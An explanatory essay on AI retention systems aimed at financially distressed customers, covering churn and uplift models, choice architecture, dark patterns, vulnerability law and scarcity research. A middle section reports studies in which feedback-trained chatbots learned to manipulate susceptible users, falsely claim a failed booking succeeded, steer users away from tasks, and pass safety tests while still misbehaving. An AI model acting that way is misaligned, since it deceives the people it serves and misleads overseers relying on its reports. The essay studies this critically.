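# AI systems that retain financially distressed customers: where legitimate choice architecture ends

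## Customer retention, choice architecture and financial distress

Customer retention is a company's effort to keep customers who might otherwise cancel, switch to a competitor or stop using a service. Companies now use AI systems for much of this work, both to estimate who is about to leave and to choose what to show, offer or say to them. Some of those customers are in financial distress, meaning they can barely cover their essential bills and debt payments, or cannot cover them at all. A well-timed offer may spare them a fee they would have struggled to pay, but the same system may also keep them paying for something they cannot afford. The limits of acceptable practice are partly an ethical question and partly a legal one, and developers have to build those limits into the software.

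### How companies keep customers

*In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017), a review of the research, defines retention as "the customer continuing to transact with the firm". Churn occurs when the customer stops. The review cites an estimate that a 1% rise in the retention rate adds nearly 5% to the total value of a company's customer base.

A company can try to retain customers before or after they try to cancel. In a reactive campaign, it waits until a customer tries to cancel, then makes a save offer, such as a discount, a pause or another inducement to stay. These offers tend to be generous because the company knows it is about to lose the customer. They also teach customers that threatening to leave gets them a better deal.

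In a proactive campaign, the company acts earlier, using a churn model, a program that predicts which customers will leave. The predictions can be rough. In a tournament of churn models that Ascarza and colleagues describe, the 10% of customers with the highest scores were about twice as likely to leave as the average customer. But only about 2% of all customers left, so roughly 96% of that top group were going to stay anyway.

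Ascarza and colleagues report evidence that a retention campaign can drive away some customers who would otherwise have stayed. They suggest that many customers stay from habit, and that the message prompts them to ask whether they still want the service. They conclude that the best people to target are those who are likely to leave and whom an offer would sway. Finding them requires an estimate of uplift, the change in a customer's chance of staying that an action causes. Habit also matters when a customer is short of money, because some of a subscription company's income comes from people who have not thought about the subscription lately, and a company that wants to keep that income does best to leave them alone.

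### What the AI system decides

A company trying to retain customers first has to decide whom to act on. When a customer messages its chatbot, software has to work out whether the customer means to leave and whether to reply automatically or bring in a member of staff. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) compared 25 systems on this task. The best performers included several typed decision models, a new kind of model that answers a fixed question about a text with a probability for each possible answer. The top six systems reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 (1 is perfect, and both missed departures and false alarms lower the score). They could handle 96 to 100% of messages without staff while staying 95% accurate, typically in 0.26 to 0.60 seconds. Crowd workers wrote the test messages, mostly about Swiss telecom operators, so real customers' messages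 may be harder to classify. The label also records only whether a customer means to leave, so someone who has run out of money gets the same label as someone who has found a better deal.

The choice of offer comes next. CARRE, a prototype that Kim, Park and Cho (2026) describe in a paper of the same name, picks from a fixed list of six actions for telecom customers: a discount, a 12-month contract, a 24-month contract, automatic bank payment, an online security service and a technical support service. For each candidate it recalculates the customer's predicted risk of leaving as if the customer had accepted, and then subtracts a penalty for cost:

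score = (risk now − risk after the action) − 0.25 × (cost of the action ÷ cost of the dearest action)

The system recommends the action with the highest score. "Cost" is a weight the researchers assigned to reflect how difficult and expensive each action is to carry out. The formula does not include the customer's budget. A 24-month contract can score highest simply because people on long contracts rarely leave, even though it locks in a customer whose income has just fallen. Kim and colleagues tested CARRE on a public dataset, and the gains they report are changes in predicted risk, so nobody yet knows how real customers would respond.

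A simpler design, described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026), uses a lookup table that maps each main reason for a high churn score to a set offer. A customer who pays by electronic check, for example, gets an incentive to switch to automatic payment. This is convenient for a household with money in the bank, but when the balance is too low, an automatic payment can bounce or overdraw the account. A retention specialist might have spotted the problem, but sees only a risk tier, three reasons and the recommended action.

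AI systems also choose when to message customers and through which channel. In *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), who work for the marketing software company Aampe, followed one such system for 11 months in a delivery app's campaign to win back about 8.8 million inactive users. The system assembled each message from parts that marketers had written, then picked the hour and a channel such as push notification, email or text message. It learned from app opens and purchases. For comparison, a random tenth of users, the holdout group, kept getting the app's usual messages.

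Marketers kept refining the messages for the first four months, and the system ran without them for the last seven. Compared with the holdout group, days on which users opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3% in the first period and 57% in the second. Days with a purchase or similar event rose by only 0.3% and then 0.2%, and the second increase was within the margin of error.

*CRMAgent* (Quan, Li and Chen, 2025) used language models to rewrite 3,957 marketing messages to make them more persuasive. In a blind comparison, a language model chose the rewrite over the original 78% of the time (67% for messages to customers who were drifting away). This is weak evidence about how people would respond, since GPT-4o both wrote and judged the rewrites, but it does show the kind of wording such a system can produce. One rewrite added the words "Limited Time Offer", which is useful information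 if the offer really ends soon. Otherwise the company has lied to the customer, even though no employee wrote the message. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a paper on automated messages of this kind, lists false urgency among the risks in food delivery.

### Why no screen or script is neutral

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. A company has to present its options somehow, so it can't avoid influencing its customers. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) illustrates this with an imaginary school cafeteria, whose director finds that children eat more of whatever sits at eye level or at either end of the line. She could arrange the food at random, or she could arrange it to make the children best off, to match what they would have picked on their own, to favour the suppliers who pay the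 largest bribes, or to maximise profit.

She cannot stay neutral by matching the children's own picks, because what they pick depends on the order of the food. A random order is neutral in a sense, but it would scatter the salad ingredients along the line and leave some schools with worse diets than others.

The same holds for defaults, because some rule has to determine what happens if a person does nothing. Thaler and colleagues give the example of automatically renewing magazine subscriptions, which leave many people paying for years for magazines they do not read. A company can avoid a default by making people choose before continuing, but people often find this a nuisance, and someone still has to decide which option to list first.

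A cancellation screen, like a cafeteria line, has to arrange its options somehow, and the arrangement affects what people choose. One button is larger or higher than another, and a default determines what happens to the subscription if the customer closes the window halfway through. A chatbot also has to word its reply somehow, and "Done" and "Are you sure?" will lead to different numbers of cancellations.

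A company has to choose some arrangement, but it does not have to choose the one that keeps the most customers. Thaler and colleagues themselves warn about self-serving architects, with pushy mortgage brokers as their example. The children in the cafeteria also arrive without having said what they want, whereas a customer who types "please cancel my subscription" has told the company at least what they were inclined to do before seeing any screen. The argument that no design is neutral is therefore strongest when a company is deciding whether to send an unprompted offer, and much weaker once a customer has asked to leave.

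### When staying helps and when it hurts

Leaving a service is not always better for people who are short of money, so the rule cannot simply be to let them go quickly, as three services show.

Whether a financially distressed customer should stay depends on facts about the customer that a churn score does not contain. A borrower who stays with a lender may keep a repayment plan that a new lender would not offer, or may go on renewing a loan whose charges grow faster than the balance falls. An insurance customer who cancels saves this month's premium but must pay in full for the next burst pipe or car crash. If the policy duplicates cover the customer already has, cancelling is plainly right. A therapy app may be the only support a person has during a bad year, but its daily chats may also delay a visit to a doctor, and money worries may be part of what is making the person ill.

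Competition will not necessarily make companies care about their customers' welfare. *AI in Consumer Finance*, a study of the American market by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, argues that the faults of these systems follow from what companies optimise. A system tuned for engagement may tell people what they want to hear, and one tuned for revenue may produce prices that nobody can understand. In the organisation's 2025 survey of 4,073 US adults, 75% were worried to some degree that financial companies' use of AI might treat people unfairly or with bias, and 8% believed that current laws protect them adequately.

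Three public bodies do much of the writing and enforcement of those laws in the UK, the US and the EU. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets conduct standards for around 35,500 financial firms, supervises them and acts against those that fall short. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against anticompetitive, unfair and deceptive business practices across broad sectors of the economy. The European Commission proposes new EU laws, which take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union agree on the text.

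### An invented example: the cash-advance app

An invented company that runs a cash-advance app makes it easier to compare practices. The app pays customers a small sum before payday and takes it back when their wages arrive. Real companies sell this service too, and the FTC's *Protecting Consumers from Fraud and Deception* lists more than $15.8 million in refunds from one of them, Cleo AI, to customers it misled.

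The invented app charges £8 a month and has 10,000 customers, so it takes in £80,000 a month. One thousand of the customers are in financial distress, and they pay £8,000 of that total. Suppose 200 of the thousand each pay for six months that they would have been better off without. Each loses £48. Averaged over all 10,000 customers, the loss is 96p per person, which would be easy to miss in a company-wide report.

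One of the thousand is overdrawn and asks the app's chatbot to cancel. The system can respond in six ways:

- cancel at once and confirm it
- offer a free pause, with no fee until the customer restarts or the pause runs out
- offer a discount on the monthly fee
- add steps, such as a questionnaire or an instruction to phone during office hours
- make an emotional appeal, for instance that the customer is giving up on their goals
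- point the customer to free debt advice

Some of these can be combined. For example, the system could cancel at once and mention debt advice in the same message. The effects of several also depend on details the customer may not notice. If the fee restarts automatically after the pause, the pause may only postpone the problem to a month when the customer has forgotten about it. If the discount halves the fee for three months, a customer who accepts and then does nothing pays £84 over the next year, while one who cancels pays the app nothing. The £84 could still be worth paying if the advances keep the customer out of a costlier overdraft, but otherwise it could be a waste.

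### Where the line might fall

There are at least six plausible places to draw the line, and they give different verdicts on the overdrawn customer's case.

Freedom to leave is the easiest standard to check. A practice meets it if the customer can still cancel without much trouble. That rules out requiring a phone call during office hours but allows the emotional appeal if there is a working cancel button beside it. To meet the honesty standard, whatever the system tells the customer must be true and leave no false impression. The appeal might pass here too, if the customer really did set a savings goal in the app and is abandoning it. Someone who cares about respect for deliberation would still object that a company should give people reasons to weigh, not sway worried customers by making them feel guilty.

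The discount passes all of these tests if the company states its terms clearly. A critic could still call it unfair because the company knows that an overdrawn person will find it hard to refuse £4 off today, and profits from that weakness. The company can reply that the customer read the terms and agreed to them, but it is disputed how much that agreement is worth when the customer had £3 in the bank and rent due on Friday. The remaining test is whether customers end up better or worse off than if the app had simply cancelled. Answering that requires data beyond the conversation, on customers' finances over the following months, both for those who stayed and for those whom the app let go.

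## What a system learns when it is rewarded for keeping customers

A company that trains a retention system often has no data on its customers' finances over the following months. It does know which customers stayed, so it trains the system to increase the number who stay. This can lead the system to treat financially distressed customers differently from everyone else, even if nobody at the company intended it.

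### From churn scores to uplift

A churn model is trained on records of past customers, which show what the company knew about each one on some date and whether that customer had left a few months later. The model finds combinations of facts that tended to come before a departure and uses them to estimate each current customer's probability of leaving. In an early example, Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues worked with records of nearly 47,000 US mobile subscribers, including their billing, credit and complaint histories. Missed bills and poor credit often accompany hardship, so a churn model can give struggling customers high scores even when no field in its data measures hardship directly.

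Uplift is the difference between two probabilities. For a customer with data x:

uplift(x) = P(stays | contacted, x) − P(stays | not contacted, x)

Uplift is the chance that a given type of customer stays if the company contacts them, minus the chance that they stay if it does not. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the company compares customers it contacted with similar ones in a holdout group. Someone with a 90% chance of leaving has zero uplift if the message would make no difference, and negative uplift if it would make them more likely to leave.

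Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, argued that companies should choose customers for retention offers by uplift, whatever their risk of leaving. In two field experiments, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal message for some members, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza estimated each customer's uplift from their past behaviour and demographics. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers this way cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with choosing those most likely to leave. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave raised churn.

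Neither company ran the two targeting rules side by side. The comparison is a simulation based on the field data, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. The method is reasonable because the companies had contacted people at random. For any rule, Ascarza could look at the customers it would have picked and compare those who got the message with those who did not.

Contacting likely leavers can still reduce churn. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports that, in a randomised trial at a large telecom provider, listing likely leavers for a phone call lowered their churn rate by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. The trial compared calling these customers with leaving them alone, so it doesn't show whether calling other customers would have reduced churn more.

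An earlier experiment by Ascarza is more relevant to customers who are short of money. A mobile operator recommended plans meant to minimise customers' costs. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who got a recommendation left, compared with 6% of those who did not. Ascarza says in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* that the message was "a wake-up call" for some people about how much they were spending. Departures were highest among customers whose usage was erratic or falling and those who had run up large charges beyond their plan. Leaving may well have been the right decision for some of them. But the company would count each departure as a failure, and a system trained on the results would stop sending these customers the advice.

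### A worked example

Suppose the invented cash-advance app has 10,000 customers, 1,000 of them in financial distress, and tests a message asking people to stay. Sending the message costs £0.50 per person. Each extra customer still there after 90 days adds a margin of £24, which is three months of the £8 fee, ignoring the company's other costs.

| Customers | Stay without message | Stay with message | Uplift | Earned per message | After £0.50 cost |
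| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In financial distress | 60% | 72% | 12 points | £2.88 | +£2.38 |
| Everyone else | 80% | 81% | 1 point | £0.24 | −£0.26 |

The amount earned is the uplift multiplied by £24. Messaging all 10,000 customers would make only £40, because a £2,340 loss on the other customers would nearly cancel the £2,380 gain on the distressed ones. Messaging only the distressed customers would earn the most.

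A system can learn something close to this policy even if the company's database has no "distress" variable. The app records how often each customer takes an advance, how large it is and whether their last payment failed. Messaging a group is profitable if its average uplift is above about 2.1 points (£0.50 ÷ £24). If a share p of the group is in distress, its average uplift is 1 + 11p points, which reaches that threshold when p is just under 10%. So the system could profitably message everyone with a recent failed payment, even if most of them aren't in distress.

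There is evidence that customers respond differently for reasons a company's data does not capture. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Learning from Many Experiments*, analysed 140 text-message campaigns by a Middle Eastern telecom provider, covering about 580,000 customers over 96 weeks. Each week the company randomly left some eligible customers out. About two-thirds of the variation in the messages' effects came from differences between customers that the recorded data could not explain. Ebbes and colleagues could still estimate these differences from how the same people had reacted to earlier campaigns, and using these estimates produced about 80% of the gain from better targeting. The estimates don't show why a customer responds, so someone who enjoys a bargain and someone who can't afford to refuse an offer can get the same score.

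The worked example assumes that distress makes people more responsive to the message. This assumption can fail in two ways. A customer with an empty account may have to leave regardless of the message. If the message raised retention among distressed customers only from 60% to 61%, sending it would lose money on everybody, and the best policy would be to send nothing. The message could also backfire, as the plan recommendations did. If it lowered retention among distressed customers from 60% to 56%, the system would learn not to message them, and those who had forgotten about the fee would keep paying it.

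Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of money changes people's decisions, but the wording of a message also matters. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's compliance with a language model's manipulative wording varied with the framing, even across comparable tasks, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. It concludes that susceptibility is not necessarily a fixed trait, which seems to conflict with the lasting differences between customers that Ebbes and colleagues found. Both could be right, since some people may respond more than others on average and still vary a good deal from one message to the next. If so, a company would need to measure uplift again whenever it changed the message.

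Distressed customers may be the people who most need an offer, so targeting them is not harmful in itself. But the reward is the same whether staying helps them or hurts them. In the example, the message keeps 120 distressed customers who would otherwise have left. If the advances save 80 of them from overdraft charges larger than the fee, and the other 40 pay for something they don't need, the company earns £2,880 before the cost of the messages. It would earn the same if 40 gained and 80 lost, and the system would learn the same policy.

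### Revenue from customers who forget or delay

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large payment card network to estimate how much revenue ten popular US subscription services get from customers who forget to cancel or keep putting it off.

A payment record does not show whether the customer meant to renew, so the researchers looked at what happened when a card expired or went missing. The customer then usually had to enter new card details to keep the subscription, so doing nothing ended it instead of renewing it. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by about 8 percentage points a month around the replacement, compared with 2 points in other months. The difference should have been small if nearly everyone who was paying still wanted the service. Grocery and petrol purchases on the account returned to their old level after the replacement,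 which suggests that people had not simply moved their spending to another card.

Einav and colleagues built two models to convert the drop into revenue. In the first, a subscriber cancels once the service is worth less to them than its price, but only in a month when they think about it. The researchers estimated that the average subscriber makes an active choice in 18% of months, ranging from about 4% to 50% across the services. Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% compared with what the services would have earned if everyone paid attention every month. The increase was 14% for the least affected service and 230% for the most affected, whose subscribers stayed for an average of 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

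In the second model, subscribers always pay attention but find cancelling burdensome, and revenue rises by 120% on average. The two models fit the data about equally well, so the card records cannot show whether subscribers forget to cancel or put it off. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the bigger cause, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

These figures may overstate what companies would lose if people were attentive. The calculation holds prices and sign-ups fixed, but some people foresee that they will forget to cancel. In a European newspaper's field experiment that Einav and colleagues cite, people were less likely to subscribe when the subscription renewed automatically. The calculation also assumes that cancellations are permanent, but about 20% of those who stopped for two months or more came back during the 25 months of data.

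The result most relevant to financial distress concerns the 1.4% of customers who had used their card to borrow cash, which is usually expensive. Their subscriptions fell more sharply than other customers' when the card was replaced, and the ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was on average 75% larger for them. Einav and colleagues treat this kind of borrowing as a sign of low financial sophistication. Some of these people were probably also short of money, but the records do not show how many.

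If a retention system could send forgetful subscribers a notice of the next payment, it would learn not to, because the notice would lower retention. A system rewarded only for retention would also not recommend requiring an active choice every six months, which Einav and colleagues estimate would remove 45% of the extra revenue in their inattention model and 48% in their other model.

### Chatbots trained on engagement

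In the examples above, the company wrote the messages and the system chose who got them. A language model writes its own replies, so its training can also affect what it tells people.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested this kind of reward on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They used records of past conversations to train a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to predict whether the user would keep talking after a reply and whether they would ask for a different one. They left the chatbot itself unchanged. It drafted several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

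The experiment compared groups of at least 10,000 new chatbot users. Thirty days later, retention was 30.3% higher in relative terms with the reward model than without it. Longer conversations did not always bring higher retention. Another version of the reward model, which predicted only whether the conversation would continue, produced the longest conversations, 23.6% longer than with no reward model, but raised retention by only 12.1%.

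The designers set out to make the chatbot more engaging and entertaining for real users, and they succeeded. They did not measure whether users were better off, so a lonely person who enjoyed the conversations and one who lost sleep over them would both have counted as successes if they came back.

### Models that learned to single people out

A model can also learn behaviour that its designers did not ask for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to win approval from other language models that played users and rated its replies.

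In one set of conversations, simulated users sought therapy-style support and described a temptation such as taking drugs. Some approved if the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while advising the others properly. The users' background descriptions gave it clues, such as a hint that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result held even when the researchers did not tell the model that these users were gullible. As in the cash-advance example, the model learned to treat a small group differently because doing so earned a higher reward.

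In another set, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that kept failing. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests could have believed the problem was fixed.

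The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. A customer service chatbot could similarly change the subject or raise doubts when someone wants to cancel, and a filter that looks for false statements would miss it.

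The experiments show what training can produce if a few users reward a chatbot for bad advice. They cannot establish how many real people would do so, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would give approval.

### Evidence from real users since 2025

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a Llama model on feedback from real users. They used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, partly because it correlated with retention. A 10-point rise in the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

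Researchers rewarded a model for replies likely to get a heart reaction from users, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and then randomly assigned users to different versions. The version with the strongest heart reward got 28% more hearts, though only about one reply in a thousand got a heart to begin with. Its helpfulness score was 16% lower. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

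The model also began to say goodbye for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had received more hearts in the training data. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn. The designers had picked a signal linked to retention, but rewarding it taught the model to end conversations. A version with a weaker heart reward did not repeat its goodbyes, and it gained 9.7% more hearts with a 4% loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is high, so that the model can't sacrifice helpfulness to get more of them.

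There is also evidence that real users, like the simulated ones, sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) identified real conversations with a language model that had the potential to disempower users, broadly by weakening their judgement or control over their choices. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than they gave conversations overall. This doesn't show that the users were harmed, because the ratings recorded only their reactions in the moment and the conversations had only the potential for harm. But a company that trained a model on those ratings could end up encouraging more such conversations.

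None of these studies of real users shows a deployed model singling out susceptible people. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, and a change affecting only 2% of users could easily go unnoticed in those averages. So Williams and colleagues' finding about targeting still rests on simulated users.

Some people describe using chatbots more than they want to. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. These users said their chatbot use conflicted with the rest of their lives and that they relapsed after trying to stop. Someone who quits an app in the first week and relapses on day 30 counts as retained on the measure Irvine and colleagues used. Because these users chose to post about a problem, the study can't show how common it is.

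Pressing people to stay can also drive them away. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use language models for mental-health support, describes one participant who began avoiding companion chatbots after learning how they manipulate users who try to say goodbye. The study argues that features which keep people engaged have foreseeable effects on vulnerable users, whether a developer added them deliberately or they emerged from training.

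## Financial distress as a kind of vulnerability

Customers are vulnerable when their circumstances put them at greater risk of harm from a firm's conduct. If a retention system singles out customers who are short of money, whether the company owes them extra care depends partly on whether they are vulnerable. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about which circumstances count, so someone who is behind on the bills is vulnerable under some definitions but not others.

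### Groups, situations and designs

One approach treats certain groups as vulnerable, such as children, elderly people and people with disabilities. This gives companies a simple list to check, but the list includes a retired banker with ample savings and omits a healthy 40-year-old who lost her job last week.

Vulnerability can also be a situation that people enter and leave. The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers allows for both lasting traits and passing troubles. It names four drivers:

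- health: an illness or disability that affects daily life
- life events: for example, bereavement, divorce or redundancy
- resilience: little ability to absorb a financial or emotional shock
- capability: little skill or confidence with money, reading or technology

An overdrawn customer of the invented cash-advance app has low resilience, however healthy and good with money they are.

Dark patterns are designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct users into choices they would not otherwise make. Some researchers argue that these designs can make anyone vulnerable, because they exploit mental shortcuts that nearly everyone uses. Rossi, Carli and colleagues, in *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?*, accept this but think it incomplete, because some people still suffer more than others. They divide vulnerability into how likely a design is to influence someone and how badly that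 person suffers if it does.

### Whether ordinary arrears count in law

A customer who is two months behind on her electricity bill may be 35, healthy, employed and able to understand her contracts. She still counts as vulnerable under the FCA's resilience driver if she could not afford another unexpected bill. It is less clear whether she counts as vulnerable under EU law.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law on unfair selling, refers to consumers who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Read literally, this leaves out customers whose only vulnerability is financial distress. The European Commission's 2021 guidance says that vulnerability can also depend on context, but guidance does not bind the courts.

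In November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 5(3) of the proposal covers disability, age, credulity and any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Arrears could well be a misfortune or a circumstance, but a customer who correctly works out which bill to pay first has a serious money problem and sound judgement, so she probably falls outside the definition.

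The DSA Observatory (2026), which studies EU platform law, had recommended a clause against exploiting "digital vulnerability". The clause would have put more weight on what the company does, but Article 5(3) still defines vulnerability by the consumer's own traits and difficulties.

If an AI system meets the EU AI Act's tests for distorted behaviour and significant harm, the Act bans it from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific "social or economic situation". That last phrase fits arrears better, since it does not mention impaired judgement. However, the Act's preamble gives people living in extreme poverty as an example, so a company could argue that a late electricity bill is too ordinary to count.

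### Whether a shortage of money impairs judgement

The best-known evidence that money worries impair thinking comes from Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall how they would handle a problem such as a car repair. While thinking about it, the shoppers took a test of reasoning with shapes and another that required them to resist their first impulse. When the repair cost $150, richer and poorer people did about equally well. When it cost $1,500, only the poorer half did much worse. The effects were large, at 0.88 to 0.94 standard deviations, though each experiment had only about 100 participants. Problems that used large numbers but did not involve money did not produce the same gap.

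Mani and colleagues also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before the harvest, when they were poor, and after it, when they were better off. Before the harvest, 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4% afterwards. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 shape puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. Hard physical work is unlikely to explain the difference, because the results were similar for farmers who had finished harvesting but were still waiting to be paid. Mani and colleagues equate the effects they found with about 13 IQ points.

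Later work has weakened some of the wider claims about scarcity, which in this research means having too little of something. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies online, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Only four produced a statistically significant effect. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 16 cases, and in six it went in the opposite direction. These figures come from the original article, for which O'Donnell and colleagues published a correction in 2022.

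Three of the four successes made people feel short of money and then had them make a financial or consumer decision, much like someone deciding whether to keep a subscription. But feeling short of money does not always make decisions worse. One of the three found that people who felt this way preferred material goods to experiences, which may be sensible. The audit did not repeat the study of the farmers.

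Another influential claim is that scarcity causes "tunnelling", in which people concentrate on what they lack and neglect other things, such as the interest on a loan. The main evidence was a 2012 experiment in which people played a shooting game. "Poor" players had three shots per round and "rich" players had 15. Some could borrow shots, losing two later shots for each one they borrowed. The poor players borrowed 24% of their budget and the rich players 2%. The original researchers took this as a sign that scarcity made people overlook the later loss.

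Tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, offer a simpler explanation. The poor players ran out of shots and had to decide whether to borrow in 45% of rounds, compared with 2% for the rich players. When they faced that decision, the poor players were, if anything, better at resisting. Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. A person with savings never has to decide whether to pay for a cash advance, whereas a person without savings may face that decision every month and could take more bad deals without being any worse at judging them.

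Scarcity may improve some decisions. Tho Pesch and colleagues cite studies in which people under scarcity remembered prices better and were less swayed by how a choice was framed. A customer who is short of money may notice sooner than others that the price of a "half-price" offer doubles after three months.

In *Reducing debt improves psychological functioning and changes decision-making in the poor*, Ong, Theseira and Ng (2019) studied low-income households in Singapore whose debts a charity had paid off. The Edge Singapore reported that the average family received $2,584 and that the share of the 196 participants with signs of generalised anxiety disorder fell from 78% to 53%.

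Ong and colleagues also compared people who received similar amounts of relief but had different numbers of debts cleared, because comparing the same people before and after relief cannot show how they would have changed without it. Each additional debt cleared was associated with an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation in cognitive performance. This suggests that keeping track of several debts is a burden in itself, though the number of debts cleared was not randomly assigned.

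Together, these studies make it plausible that money worries impair some people's judgement some of the time, but they do not justify assuming that a particular customer in arrears has impaired judgement. If the proposed Article 5(3) became law, a company could dispute in almost every case whether the customer's judgement was impaired.

### Whether people with less money are easier to steer

Even if financial worry lowers people's scores on puzzles, it may not make them more susceptible to misleading screens. Luguri and Strahilevitz found in an American experiment that less educated people were more susceptible to mild and moderate dark patterns, but a later British experiment did not find this.

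*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,252 people were asked to review the website of a fictitious investment product called BeanStocks. Afterwards, the site offered them a chance to invest at least £10. Some saw a neutral offer with a clear "reject" button, and others saw one of three dark patterns. Anyone who accepted went on to a payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel.

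| Offer | Accepted | Went on to choose an amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Faint "reject" button | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Two screens without a "reject" button | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Wording that shamed people for refusing | 55.4% | 11.3% |

The payment page gave people time to reconsider, and most of them did. A customer who accepts a save offer usually gets no such page, because the company already has their card details. The first column is therefore probably a better guide to how these designs would work in retention.

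The effects of the dark patterns did not differ significantly by income or education. Zac and colleagues see this as support for protecting everyone. The result fits with an American survey they cite, in which the median person showed 10 of 17 biases and biases varied more within the most educated group than between the most and least educated.

The result for income is imprecise, though. The estimated effect of the dark patterns on acceptance was 1.1 percentage points smaller for each step up a ten-step income scale, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Over five steps, the effect could be anywhere from 16 points smaller to 5 points larger for the richer group. Only 66 participants had a household income of £500 a month or less, and a low income is not the same as financial distress. The experiment gives little reason to think that distressed people are easier to steer, but it can't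 rule that out.

*Testing for Manipulation*, by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment on temporary vulnerability. In it, 7,430 people in six countries chose between two entertainment packages, the cheaper of which shared their personal data. The discount was always less than the value each person had placed on their data, so anyone who picked the cheaper package contradicted their stated preference. The researchers gave some participants an incentive to choose quickly and paid the others to explain their choice.

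People in a hurry contradicted themselves more often overall, but the dark patterns had a smaller additional effect on them. Hiding information about data sharing increased contradictory choices by 25.5% of a standard deviation among people who had time to think and by 11.8% of a standard deviation among those in a hurry. Although being rushed is not the same as being poor, the result shows how people in a weak position can make more mistakes while a dark pattern changes their behaviour less. A company that looked only at the dark pattern's additional effect could wrongly conclude that these customers needed the least protection.

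People on low incomes report more trouble with subscriptions. In a survey by the UK charity Citizens Advice, 26% of consumers said they had accidentally signed up for a subscription, compared with 46% of those receiving Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. This may be because they are easier to mislead, but they may also see more free trials, or check their accounts more closely and notice more unwanted payments. The Behavioural Insights Team, which cites the survey in a review for the charity, looked for research on 20 online design practices. For eight of them, it found no studies on whether they harm vulnerable people more than others.

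### When the same mistake costs more

A mistake can do more damage to someone in financial distress, even if they are no more likely than anyone else to make it. Mani and colleagues make the same point when they say that poverty may leave less room for error.

Suppose the invented cash-advance app has a confusing cancellation screen that traps 10% of customers who want to leave, rich or poor, and each trapped customer pays three more £8 fees before managing to cancel. A customer with savings loses £24. The fees also cause a distressed customer to miss two credit card payments, each with a £12 late charge, which brings their loss to £48. The expected loss from trying to cancel is therefore £2.40 for the customer with savings and £4.80 for the distressed one. Even if the screen trapped only 6% of distressed customers, their expected loss would still be higher, at £2.88.

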